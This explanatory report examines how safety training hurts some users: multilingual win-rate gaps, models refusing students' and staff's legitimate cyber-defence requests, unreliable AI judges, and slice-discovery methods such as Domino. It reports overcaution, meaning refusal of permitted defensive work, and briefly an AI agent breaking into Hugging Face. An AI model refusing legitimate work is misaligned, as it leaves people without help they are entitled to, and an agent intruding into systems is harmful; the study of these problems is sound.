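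The everyday prompts are also the best evidence that a flaw in Qwen2.5's reference copy doesn't explain much of the gap. Removing refusals lowered the copy's ability scores by 2.5 points in English but by only 0.3 to 1.4 in the other five languages. A copy with weaker English loses more comparisons in English, which makes the cost of safety training there look smaller and the gap larger. If this effect were strong, it should have produced a gap on everyday prompts too. Gemma's copy lost slightly more ability in the other languages than in English, so Gemma's true gap may be larger than the measured one.

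Another possibility is that the judge is less reliable outside English. Random verdicts pull a win rate toward 50%, and Gemma's English rate is far below that, so more random verdicts in Korean would create a gap by themselves. But to explain all 20.1 points, about 62% of the Korean verdicts would have to be random, in addition to any errors the judge makes in English.

The comparison with human readers makes that very unlikely. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66 for English, 0.63 for Korean and 0.65 for Chinese, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When both the person and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time. A second AI judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages in the same order with slightly smaller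 gaps. There was no human comparison for Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai, and Gemma's gap was largest in Thai.

Even a reliable judge could find a gap between languages when safety training has done no harm. If both versions of Gemma write less fluent Korean than English, their Korean answers may be harder to tell apart, which would move the win rate toward 50%. The everyday prompts would reveal this only if the tuned model also won most of the English comparisons on them, but the paper reports only the gaps for those prompts, not the English win rates.

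Translation adds some uncertainty too. Native speakers rated the faithfulness of the Korean and Chinese prompts at nearly 4.8 out of 5. But half of the XSTest prompts rely on homonyms or figures of speech, such as "killing" a computer process. A faithful translation may use an ordinary word for stopping a program, so the prompt no longer looks dangerous. The results would then understate how much speakers of other languages lose out on prompts with an equally alarming word.

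### A matched pair trained from the same starting point

Yoon and colleagues also trained two models themselves, which avoids the problems with altered copies. They started both from the pre-trained version of Qwen3-8B and trained them on the same 60,000 instructions, divided equally among the six languages. For one model, they added another 20,000 ordinary instructions in those languages. For the other, they added 20,000 English safety examples, which taught it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that look similar. They mixed the added data with the shared data, so each model had a single round of training.

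English had the highest cost:

| Language | Safety Cost |
|---|---|
| English | 57.9% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% |
| Chinese | 41.5% |
| Arabic | 41.4% |
| Thai | 39.5% |

English was also the only language in which the judge preferred the model without safety training, so it is the only regression slice on this measure. The researchers left out Korean because these small models often produced broken Korean.

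This is the only part of the study in which Yoon and colleagues added safety training to a model and measured the change, and the result is the opposite of the headline finding. They present it as a test of their method, since comparing the larger Qwen3 model with its altered copy had also shown a larger loss in English. The results differ more for Chinese, where the loss was 1.8 points smaller than in English in the large model and 16.4 points smaller in the small one. The researchers think Alibaba gave the large model more Chinese safety data, but they have not tested this.

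The two models differ in more than safety. One was trained on additional multilingual data and the other on additional English data, and the answers probably differed in style too. These differences could matter, because changing the example answers in Han's Korean experiment reversed the direction of an effect. A stricter test would give the second model harmless English instructions written in the same style as the safety data.

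All the safety examples were in English, so English speakers may have lost out most because the training affected English most. Translating the examples into Thai might reduce the number of harmful answers in Thai but also make Thai speakers lose out more.

### When a low cost means weak safety training

If a model learns to refuse only in English, its answers in another language will be about the same before and after safety training. Speakers of that language lose nothing on harmless requests, but they also get no protection from harmful answers. A developer who tested only harmless prompts might conclude that the training treated them fairly. The developer can detect the problem by also sending harmful requests and measuring how much safety training reduces the rate of harmful answers, a reduction Yoon and colleagues call Safety Gain.

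They use this to explain Qwen3's lower cost outside English, arguing that its safety training fails to take effect there. Their figures give this only weak support:

| Qwen3-32B | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, copy | Safety Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.7% | 78.7% | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 3.5% | 75.9% | 72.4 |
| Thai | 6.7% | 77.1% | 70.5 |
| Arabic | 7.0% | 77.1% | 70.2 |
| Vietnamese | 7.9% | 77.5% | 69.5 |
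| Korean | 10.2% | 75.2% | 65.1 |

Missing safety training can't be the main reason for a gap of 10 points, because the original model generally refused harmful requests in every language. It gave harmful answers equally often in Thai and English, yet Thai had a Safety Cost 12.4 points lower. Korean fits the explanation better, since the model gave somewhat more harmful answers in Korean than in English and Korean had a lower Safety Cost.

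Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found a much sharper difference in refusals between English and Swahili. They asked GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences in each language, such as "A [group] is known for", varying the social group. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones, while Gemini refused none in either language. About 62% of GPT-5.2's refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and it refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person".

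Zhang and colleagues count all of these as false refusals, which is debatable. A sentence about what an ethnic group is known for invites a stereotype, and their AI judge found one in more than 40% of GPT-5.2's completions in both languages. Swahili speakers got less protection if declining was the right response, but English speakers got worse service if it wasn't, and counting refusals can't determine which. The study also had no earlier version of GPT-5.2 to compare with, so it can't show that safety training caused the difference.

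Poor translation may also have contributed to the difference in refusals. The researchers used Google Translate, and native speakers found frequent errors in grammar and in the names of groups. Zhang and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't depend on translation quality, but a model may miss a sensitive term if the Swahili word for it is wrong. The errors are unlikely to account for all 169 refusals, since many involved common terms, but the result would be stronger if Swahili speakers had written the prompts.

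### Losses without a refusal

Refusals explain most of the gap on OR-Bench-Hard. Gemma refused 22% of those prompts in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while its reference copy refused none in either language. The Safety Cost differed by almost the same amount, at 24% in English and 54% in Vietnamese.

Refusals can't explain the gap between English and Korean on XSTest. Gemma refused 15% of the English prompts and 11% of the Korean ones, but Korean speakers lost 17 points more from safety training. In an audit that counted only refusals, Korean speakers would have appeared slightly better off.

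To find out what else differed, Yoon and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify the judge's reasons in the pairs where both versions had answered. The most common reasons were that the winning answer was more practical or more comprehensive. In one example, a user asked how to check that security cameras work. The tuned Qwen2.5 listed ten steps and the reference copy fourteen, including a test of the alarm connection. The judge rated the longer list slightly better.

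Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses detail and accuracy. The classification doesn't show this, because it includes reasons for preferring either version, and the tuned model was preferred more often for Gemma and Qwen2.5. A difference of four steps could also be ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. A stronger test would generate several answers with each version and check whether the tuned one consistently leaves out the same information.

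Han measured a loss of this kind directly, although the training targeted the model's writing style, not safety. The test used 48 Korean prompts about investments, where industry rules require warnings such as the possible loss of principal. An automatic detector found the required warnings in 27.6% of cases before the training and 6.1% afterwards. A second, looser detector also recorded a drop of about 22 percentage points. In the new style, a typical answer was 152 characters long, down from more than 1,300.

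Han then told both models how long their answers should be. At 100 or 200 characters, the models showed no clear difference in how often they gave the warnings, but at 400 or 800 the restyled model gave them 3 to 5 points less often. So the restyled model had mostly kept its ability to give the warnings, and the original also left them out when it had to be brief. The stored records don't confirm which model produced each set of answers, so the exact figures are less certain.

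Setting the length in advance avoids the problem with Yoon and colleagues' length matching because it doesn't discard pairs based on length, which the training changed. The 22-point drop is what users experience, since most people don't specify a length. The smaller gap shows how much of the loss a developer could undo by letting the model write more.

### How far to trust automatic judges

Developers need AI judges to find losses like these, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers in dozens of languages. But the losses that users find hardest to notice are also hard for AI judges to assess. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly well across languages about explicit refusals but poorly about subtler qualities such as cultural sensitivity.

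Few researchers check their judges in every language they test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found inconsistent results and a tendency to trust the judge too much, often with only one judge per study. Bilingual readers did check 5% of GPT-4o's safety verdicts for *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages, and the kappa was about 0.64. But a single figure for all languages can hide poor judging in one of them.

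A before-and-after comparison avoids this problem only if the judge makes the same errors on both versions of the model. If it wrongly flags 5% of Korean answers from each version, the errors cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested the assumption that the errors are the same and found that it can fail.

Researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, then sent it harmful requests. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so this is the reverse of safety training. Qwen3Guard, an automatic safety judge, flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards. There was no clear change in English. The increase in Korean was about the same when the researchers left out all the Korean training examples.

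Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the three training runs without knowing which version had written them. All three found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, but the increase was smaller than the judge's:

| | Increase in unsafe Korean answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 14.1 points |
| First outside reader | 6.0 points |
| Second outside reader | 10.4 points |
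| Third outside reader | 9.6 points |

The damage was real, but the judge overstated it. One researcher had also read samples of the answers and found no clear increase.

Nikkumbh and colleagues then used the same judge on answers to harmless Korean prompts. It flagged 5.6% of the answers before fine-tuning and 11.1% afterwards, perhaps partly because of the fine-tuned model's way of answering. If the whole 5.5-point rise was a mistake of this kind, subtracting it would reduce the average increase on harmful requests from 12.7 points to 7.2. This correction is rough, because nobody read the answers to the harmless prompts and some may have deserved a flag.

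The judge was also less accurate in some languages. Its kappa against human labels was 0.87 in English, 0.80 in Chinese, 0.60 in Korean and 0.49 in Swahili, with about 30 answers per language. Three other automatic judges did worse in Korean, so switching to one of them would not have solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar decline with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its accuracy at recognizing stress in social media posts fell from 90.3% in English to 82.3% in a Swahili translation, although the translation may account for some of the difference.

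Simple detectors can have the same fault. Han's two detectors looked for the same investment warnings, but their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 depending on which version of the model had written the text. A developer can compare two detectors this way without human labels. If they agree poorly on one version, the before-and-after difference may partly come from the detector.

Safety Cost could have a similar error. If GPT-5-mini favors the reference copy's style more in Korean than in English, part of the Korean gap will come from the judge. The kappa figures can't rule this out because they count disagreements the same way whichever version benefited. Across the three languages with human readers, the judge and the reader picked opposite winners in only 20 of 292 comparisons, but the paper doesn't report which version the judge favored in those 20.

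Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend testing harmless prompts with the same judge and having a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. A developer knows whom to ask about a language, but has to find and describe an unidentified group before recruiting anyone qualified to judge the answers.

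## Refused requests from people defending computer networks

A group that loses out can be defined by a task, as well as by language, dialect or name. People who defend computer networks have to ask about malicious software, stolen passwords and ways of breaking in, and an attacker would use many of the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models refused defenders' requests.

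The requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. The dataset contains 2,390 conversations, each pairing one request with one answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama-3.3-70B. Newer models have since replaced all three. A program searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm unable to". The researchers also counted deflections and vague, generic answers as refusals, so some users in the "refused" group got a little help.

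The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%, although the paper doesn't explain how the requests were divided among them. The differences between tasks were larger:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points in a computer's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
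| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis is partly a result of how Campbell and colleagues sorted the requests. They assigned tasks by keyword and put each request in the first category it matched, with log analysis last on the list. A student's request for help searching the logs for signs of a breach would therefore count under incident response.

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to use commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers instead.

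Campbell and colleagues also describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result, so it is unclear whether the refusals lowered any team's score.

### Attack words and stated authorization

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of 11 attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two sets of requests "semantically equivalent", but they came from different moments in the competition and were not matched pairs. Students who write "payload" are probably asking for different things than students who don't, and the models may be reacting to that difference.

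Attack words also explain few of the refusals. The rates of 30.5% and 11.2% average out to 12.2% only if about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack word. About 37 of those 120 were refused, out of 291 refusals in total, so a developer who looked only at requests with attack words would miss almost nine in ten refusals.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they had permission or were on the defending side, and 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers often make such claims falsely, so models may have learned to treat them as a warning sign. But people may also be more likely to explain themselves when they expect a refusal, in which case the sensitive request would cause both the explanation and the refusal. The keyword list also adds some noise because it includes "defender", which is part of the name of Microsoft's antivirus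 program.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers had a language model remove the statements of authorization and leave the rest of the request unchanged. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, the paper describes the rewritten requests as ones that had already been refused. Because models don't always give the same answer twice, some of these requests would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes. The researchers could have measured how many by resending the originals.

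The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that contained both attack words and a statement of authorization. By the same calculation, that rate is based on about ten requests.

A model can't check a claim of authorization, so it isn't obvious how it should treat one. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that developers should largely set stated purpose aside and judge the technical content. They consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much damage that attack could do and how much expertise the answer would supply, and weigh these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. Under this approach, a claim of authorization would neither help nor hurt. But experts rated the requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, especially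 about how common a request was.

### Refusals that lie close together

The most useful result for a developer without a list of groups concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. Campbell and colleagues trained several predictors, each with different information, to identify which requests the models would refuse, and tested them on requests held back from training.

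They scored the predictors by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Ties count as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

| Information given to the predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding and keyword-based labels | 0.842 |
| Embedding only | 0.827 |
| Keyword-based labels only | 0.669 |
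| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack words and stated authorization | 0.572 |
| Task category | 0.569 |

The task categories barely helped predict refusals, even though refusal rates ranged from 0% to 43.8% across them. A category can have a high refusal rate and still be a poor predictor if few requests belong to it. For example, the attack words appeared in about 13% of refused requests and 4% of answered ones, which gives an AUC of only about 0.54 on their own. The embedding provides information about every request, including the many that match no keyword.

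Campbell and colleagues then looked at each request's ten nearest neighbors, the requests with the most similar embeddings. Refusals were more than twice as common near other refusals. Of a refused request's neighbors, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3%, which the paper describes in one place as the rate for answered requests and in another as the overall rate.

This suggests that a developer could search by grouping similar requests automatically, computing the refusal rate in each group, and reading the requests in the groups with the highest rates to see what they have in common. The developer would not need to think of a category like "system hardening" beforehand. The study did not include such a search, and its predictors learned from requests already marked as refused or answered. But a developer can mark refusals in its own traffic without knowing anything about the users.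 To find regression slices, the developer would compute D(S) for each group instead of the refusal rate.

The search would be harder in ordinary traffic. All 2,390 requests came from one competition, where teams facing similar attacks may have asked nearly the same thing many times. Near-copies make neighbors more alike, and they raise the AUC if one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data. The paper doesn't mention removing near-copies. Even in this dataset, two-thirds of a refused request's neighbors got an answer, so a group found this way would contain many users whose requests were answered.

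Campbell and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that models refuse requests whose meaning is close to harmful material. The AUC figures don't establish this, because an embedding also reflects a request's topic and wording, and a list of 11 words is a weak baseline. The researchers leave open what the refused regions represent.

### Errors in counting refusals

The program that counted refusals may have created some of the clustering. Its search phrases included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", and a good answer about cleaning an infected computer could easily contain either. If the program wrongly marked such answers as refusals, most of the errors would be on questions about malware. Those questions have similar embeddings, so the errors would form their own cluster.

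Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. They marked 35% as refusals, while the program had marked 50%, and their labels matched the program's on 80% of the answers. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 answers the program marked as refusals were not refusals, and that it missed 5 real ones.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but that conclusion depends on how they chose the 200 answers. The program marked only 12.2% of all conversations as refusals, so a sample with 50% was probably weighted toward them. Suppose half the sample was marked and half unmarked. Then about 102 of the 291 answers marked as refusals in the full dataset, more than a third, would be marked wrongly, but the program would also have missed about 105 real refusals among the other 2,099 conversations. The 12.2% average would hardly change, but the errors would matter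 a great deal for any search that relies on which answers were refusals.

### Is safety training the cause?

The study had no reference model, so the link to safety training is an inference. The inference is reasonable for outright refusals, because the altered copy of Gemma stopped refusing borderline prompts. It is less certain for vague answers, which a model may also give because it lacks the knowledge to be specific. A refusal also does the user little harm if the reference model would have given a bad answer, and Campbell and colleagues did not measure the quality of any answer.

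OpenAI has since published a comparison that comes closer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company built on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to refuse fewer security requests. Approved users can also get GPT-5.6 Sol itself without the separate safety filters that screen requests, an arrangement called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how often each version completed a set of advanced security requests:

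| Version | Completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters changed the figure by only half a point, so the model itself was responsible for nearly all the refusals of these requests. Further training then raised the figure by 93 points, but that training also taught security skills, so the increase may not come only from fewer refusals. The requests were to develop attacks or get past login checks, and OpenAI wants the general model to refuse many of them. The results don't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol refuses to help with hardening or malware analysis, though OpenAI acknowledges that the filters "can also block legitimate defensive work".

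After being trained to refuse less, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting software flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports.

A general average can hide losses on security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports general safeguard results similar to those of the previous model, Sonnet 4.6. On security-related coding tests, the new model refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused harmless ones more often. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's report. The refused requests were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. If these topics made up 2% of the test and accounted for all the refusals, the model would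 have refused 11.5% of the harmless requests about them.

Refusal rates also vary widely between newer models. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and found refusal rates from 3% to 100% on harmless practice targets. Biologists may face a similar problem. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 models on research prompts built from public databases of drug targets and proteins. It also tests whether the refusal rate alone is enough to describe a model's safety, since a model can refuse often and still distinguish poorly between harmless and dangerous research.

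### Trusted access for security professionals

Security staff have had some success getting developers to respond. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, security researchers complained that it blocked harmless tasks, and the company itself called the safeguards stricter than ideal, as SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported. Anthropic later reduced mistaken blocks in Fable 5.1 but kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking. It expects the safeguards to keep blocking some harmless work.

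Both companies now check who the user is outside the conversation and relax the restrictions for people they approve. OpenAI announced *Trusted access for cyber* in February 2026, along with $10 million in credits for defensive work. Its current program, Daybreak, uses identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and Daybreak Red gives access to the specialist models.

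Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers malware analysis and incident response, two tasks that Campbell and colleagues found models often refuse. Individuals can apply with government identification, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data, and they may still meet some refusals and blocks.

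Such programs deal with the authorization problem better than a sentence in a prompt, because an attacker can copy the sentence much more easily than a verified identity. But they help only people who know about them, qualify and apply in time. Anthropic's program excludes free accounts, so a student team using them would have to pay before it could apply. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests and to keep another model ready, which is easier for a large team than for a school's only computer technician.

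Approved membership also gives a developer a list of users known to do a particular job, which developers rarely have. If the developer has retained these users' conversations, it could compute D(S) for their work directly. The result would cover only people who were frustrated or organized enough to apply, some of whom would already be using a less restricted model. The list would leave out the technician on a free account, as well as people in any occupation whose members have never persuaded a developer to set up a program for them.

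## Searching for unknown weak spots: the Domino method

The cybersecurity study found that refused requests tend to lie close together in an embedding, but it didn't search for the groups they form. Researchers had already built methods for this kind of search for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Eyuboglu and colleagues at Stanford University developed one of these methods, Domino.

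In the Domino paper's main example, models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. The models often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. If the data doesn't record whether a drain is visible, a hospital can't compare the models' accuracy on patients with and without one.

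### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues describe each example with three variables. X is the input, such as an X-ray, and Y is the correct label, such as "collapsed lung". S is a list of ones and zeros recording which hidden slices the example belongs to. A classifier has a weak spot on a slice if its accuracy there is more than a set margin below its accuracy on the other examples. They used a margin of 10 points in their tests.

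The search method receives the inputs, the correct labels and the classifier, but never sees S. It returns a set of slicing functions, written ψ, each of which marks some examples as members of a possible slice. The search succeeds if every true slice has a matching ψ for which

P(S = 1 | ψ = 1) > β.

The left side is the slice's precision, meaning the share of marked examples that belong to the hidden slice, and β is a threshold chosen in advance.

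This definition doesn't require the method to find the whole slice. Finding ten X-rays without drains would count as a success even if the data contained a thousand. That is enough to propose a group, since a person may need only a few examples to see what they have in common. But the ten could be unusually hard cases, and *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes that models often do fine on the complete group.

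### How Domino works

Domino starts by turning each input into an embedding. For photographs it uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP places pictures and words in the same space, so a photo of a dog lies near the phrase "a photo of a dog".

The next step is to fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of 25 overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a position and spread in the embedding space, and its own frequencies for the correct labels and the classifier's predictions. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which cluster each example belongs to and updating the clusters, in order to maximize

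ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

Here zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its correct label, ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction, and P(Sⱼ) is the share of the data in cluster j. The last two terms help group examples with the same label and the same prediction, such as healthy lungs that the classifier marked as collapsed.

The weight γ controls how strongly they do so. Suppose two equally large clusters fit an image's embedding and prediction equally well, but 90% of the images in the first cluster share that image's correct label, compared with 50% in the second. With γ = 1, the image is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to belong to the first cluster. With γ = 10, the value used in the tests, the ratio is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. With γ = 0, Domino would ignore errors and group the images only by similarity.

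Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ if the clusters make no sense and to raise it if the classifier does well on them. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), which proposes a rival method, calls this kind of setting hard to tune. But some such weight seems necessary. Eyuboglu's team also tried adding the classifier's error to the embedding as one more number, which often failed. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers, so the error would be one number among 129 and have little influence on the clusters.

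Domino then keeps the clusters where predictions differ most from correct labels and looks for a phrase to describe each one. It takes the cluster's average embedding, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common category, and picks the phrase closest to what remains. Without the subtraction, it might describe a cluster of misclassified birds as "birds".

### Tests on planted groups

To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases with a known weak spot. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. They made a group rare in the training data, gave it more wrong labels than the rest, or set up a misleading correlation like the one with chest drains. They then trained a classifier on each dataset and kept the case if accuracy on the group was more than 10 points lower.

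Although the planted groups had large weaknesses, Domino found them in only 36% of cases, compared with about 24% for the best earlier method. Its developers warn that such tools can give a false sense of security. The 36% figure may understate Domino's ability, because a trained classifier can also have weak spots that the researchers didn't plant. They therefore also ran tests with simulated classifiers, whose errors outside the planted group were random.

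The improvement depended on the type of weakness. For rare and mislabeled groups in photographs, about 64% of the ten examples Domino ranked highest belonged to the group, roughly twice the figure for the next-best method. For misleading correlations, skipping the embedding and grouping examples by correct label and prediction worked better. This put all the false alarms together, for instance.

On photographs, Domino's precision was nearly 15 points higher with CLIP's embeddings than with the classifier's own activations, the numbers it computes internally before making a prediction. An embedding learned from images without captions did as well as CLIP with real classifiers, but not with simulated ones. Describing the groups in words still requires an embedding learned from captioned images. Domino's top-ranked phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of the photograph cases,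 depending on the type of weakness.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, report better results than Domino on a benchmark from Domino's developers. Their method selects a limited number of examples that have high errors and are close neighbors of one another. Between 47% and 61% of its ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the planted group, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. They also point out that all such tests rely on groups somebody has already labeled, so the tests can't show how well a method finds patterns that nobody thought to label.

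### Slice Finder, GEORGE and Spotlight

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which searches tables of data for short rules such as "country = Germany and gender = male". It keeps rules that match many examples on which the model has clearly higher error than on the rest of the data, and it adjusts its significance tests for the number of rules tried. The rules are easy to read, but they can use only properties already recorded in the table.

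*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presents GEORGE, a method that clusters the examples in each category separately using the classifier's activations. It then trains a new classifier to do as well as possible on the cluster where it performs worst. Standard clustering often missed small groups, which were frequently the ones with the most errors, so GEORGE makes too many clusters at first and discards the spurious ones.

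Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Spotlight*, looks for one compact region with a high average error instead of dividing up the whole dataset. It sets a minimum size for the region so that it can't consist of only a few extreme examples. In a test on Amazon reviews, the first region it found contained reviews in Spanish, which a classifier trained only on English consistently marked as negative.

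The reviews had no language labels, so this is close to what a developer needs to find after safety training. D'Eon and colleagues also tried a simpler check, looking at the individual reviews with the largest errors, but it was less useful because almost all of those reviews had the wrong rating, such as four stars for a complaint. Spotlight did less well on a question-answering dataset, where it picked out two difficult topics but little else that the researchers could interpret.

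### A version for text

Domino's developers tested it on images and medical signals. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to text classification as Edisa. Instead of the correct label, Edisa uses the distance between that label and the classifier's predicted probabilities. For example, if the classifier gave the correct answer a probability of 0.7, it fell short by 0.3. This lets the search separate near misses from confident errors.

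Hua and colleagues trained three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on nine datasets, with tasks such as judging grammar and detecting toxic comments. They used labeled data to find clusters with many errors, then flagged new texts that fell into those clusters. The table gives the average share of flagged texts that the classifier really got wrong:

| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Least confident predictions | Random choice |
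|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.3% | 18.1% |

Domino did no better than picking the texts the classifier was least sure about. Edisa and Domino performed more similarly when the task was to gather errors that shared a known feature, such as negation. Edisa scored 29.2% and Domino 28.1% on a combined measure of precision and completeness for that task.

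Edisa was sensitive to its settings. On the grammar dataset with BERT, it flagged 38 sentences, 24 of which the classifier had misclassified. When the researchers kept all 1,024 numbers of the embedding instead of shortening it to 128, Edisa flagged one sentence, which the classifier had classified correctly. The researchers state that the method doesn't directly apply to GPT-type models or to text generation.

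### A toy example with changes in score

These methods look for weak spots in a single model, not for slices where a new model does worse than the old one. Chung and colleagues suggest adapting Slice Finder to compare two models by subtracting the first model's error on each example from the second's and searching for slices where the difference is large. They proposed this for checking a new model before release, but ran their experiments on single models.

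Domino could be extended in the same way, by replacing the correct label and the prediction with the change in score, T(x) − R(x). The developer would treat the change as a continuous quantity, as Edisa treats its error distance. Eyuboglu and colleagues did not test this extension.

Suppose a developer has ten prompts, and an embedding gives each one a position in two dimensions. A judge scores the model's answer to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after safety training. All the figures are invented.

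| Prompt | Position | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why do backs ache? | (0, 0) | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| What causes migraines? | (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Stretches for a stiff neck | (2, 0) | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Morphine dose for a dying patient | (0, 3) | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Converting a codeine dose to morphine | (2, 3) | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Why do people snore? | (4, 0) | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| How long should a nap be? | (5, 0) | 2 | 5 | +3 |
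| What causes nightmares? | (6, 0) | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Sedative dose before surgery | (4, 3) | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Highest safe dose of a sleeping pill | (6, 3) | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The average score rises from 5 to 6. After training, the dose questions and the general questions both average 6, so a search for low scores would find no difference between them.

The developer now wants to divide the prompts into two clusters. If each prompt belongs to exactly one cluster and all clusters have the same size and spread, maximizing the likelihood amounts to minimizing this cost:

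cost = Σ [squared distance from the cluster's center + γ × (change − cluster's average change)²].

One option is to separate pain from sleep. The center of the pain cluster is (1, 1.2), and the squared distances to it are 2.44, 1.44, 2.44, 4.24 and 4.24, which add up to 14.8. The average change is (3 × 3 − 2 × 2)/5 = +1, so the second part of the cost is γ times 3 × (3 − 1)² + 2 × (−2 − 1)² = 30. The sleep cluster has the same figures.

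The other option is to separate dose questions from general ones. Their centers are (3, 3) and (3, 0), and the squared distances to those centers add up to 20 and 28. The changes within each cluster are identical, so the second part of the objective is zero.

| Clusters | Cost of distances | Cost of changes | Total with γ = 0 | Total with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and sleep | 29.6 | 60 | 29.6 | 89.6 |
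| Doses and general questions | 48 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

When the search doesn't use the scores, it favors separating pain questions from sleep questions. D(S) is then +1 for both clusters, which hides the loss on dose questions. With γ = 1, the search favors separating the dose questions from the rest, and D(S) is −2 for the dose questions and +3 for the others. The favored split changes when γ is about 0.31.

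The developer would then describe the cluster and test it on a confirmation set. The developer must decide which new prompts belong to the cluster without using their change in score. Otherwise, the test would find a drop simply because it had selected prompts whose scores fell.

### No single right answer

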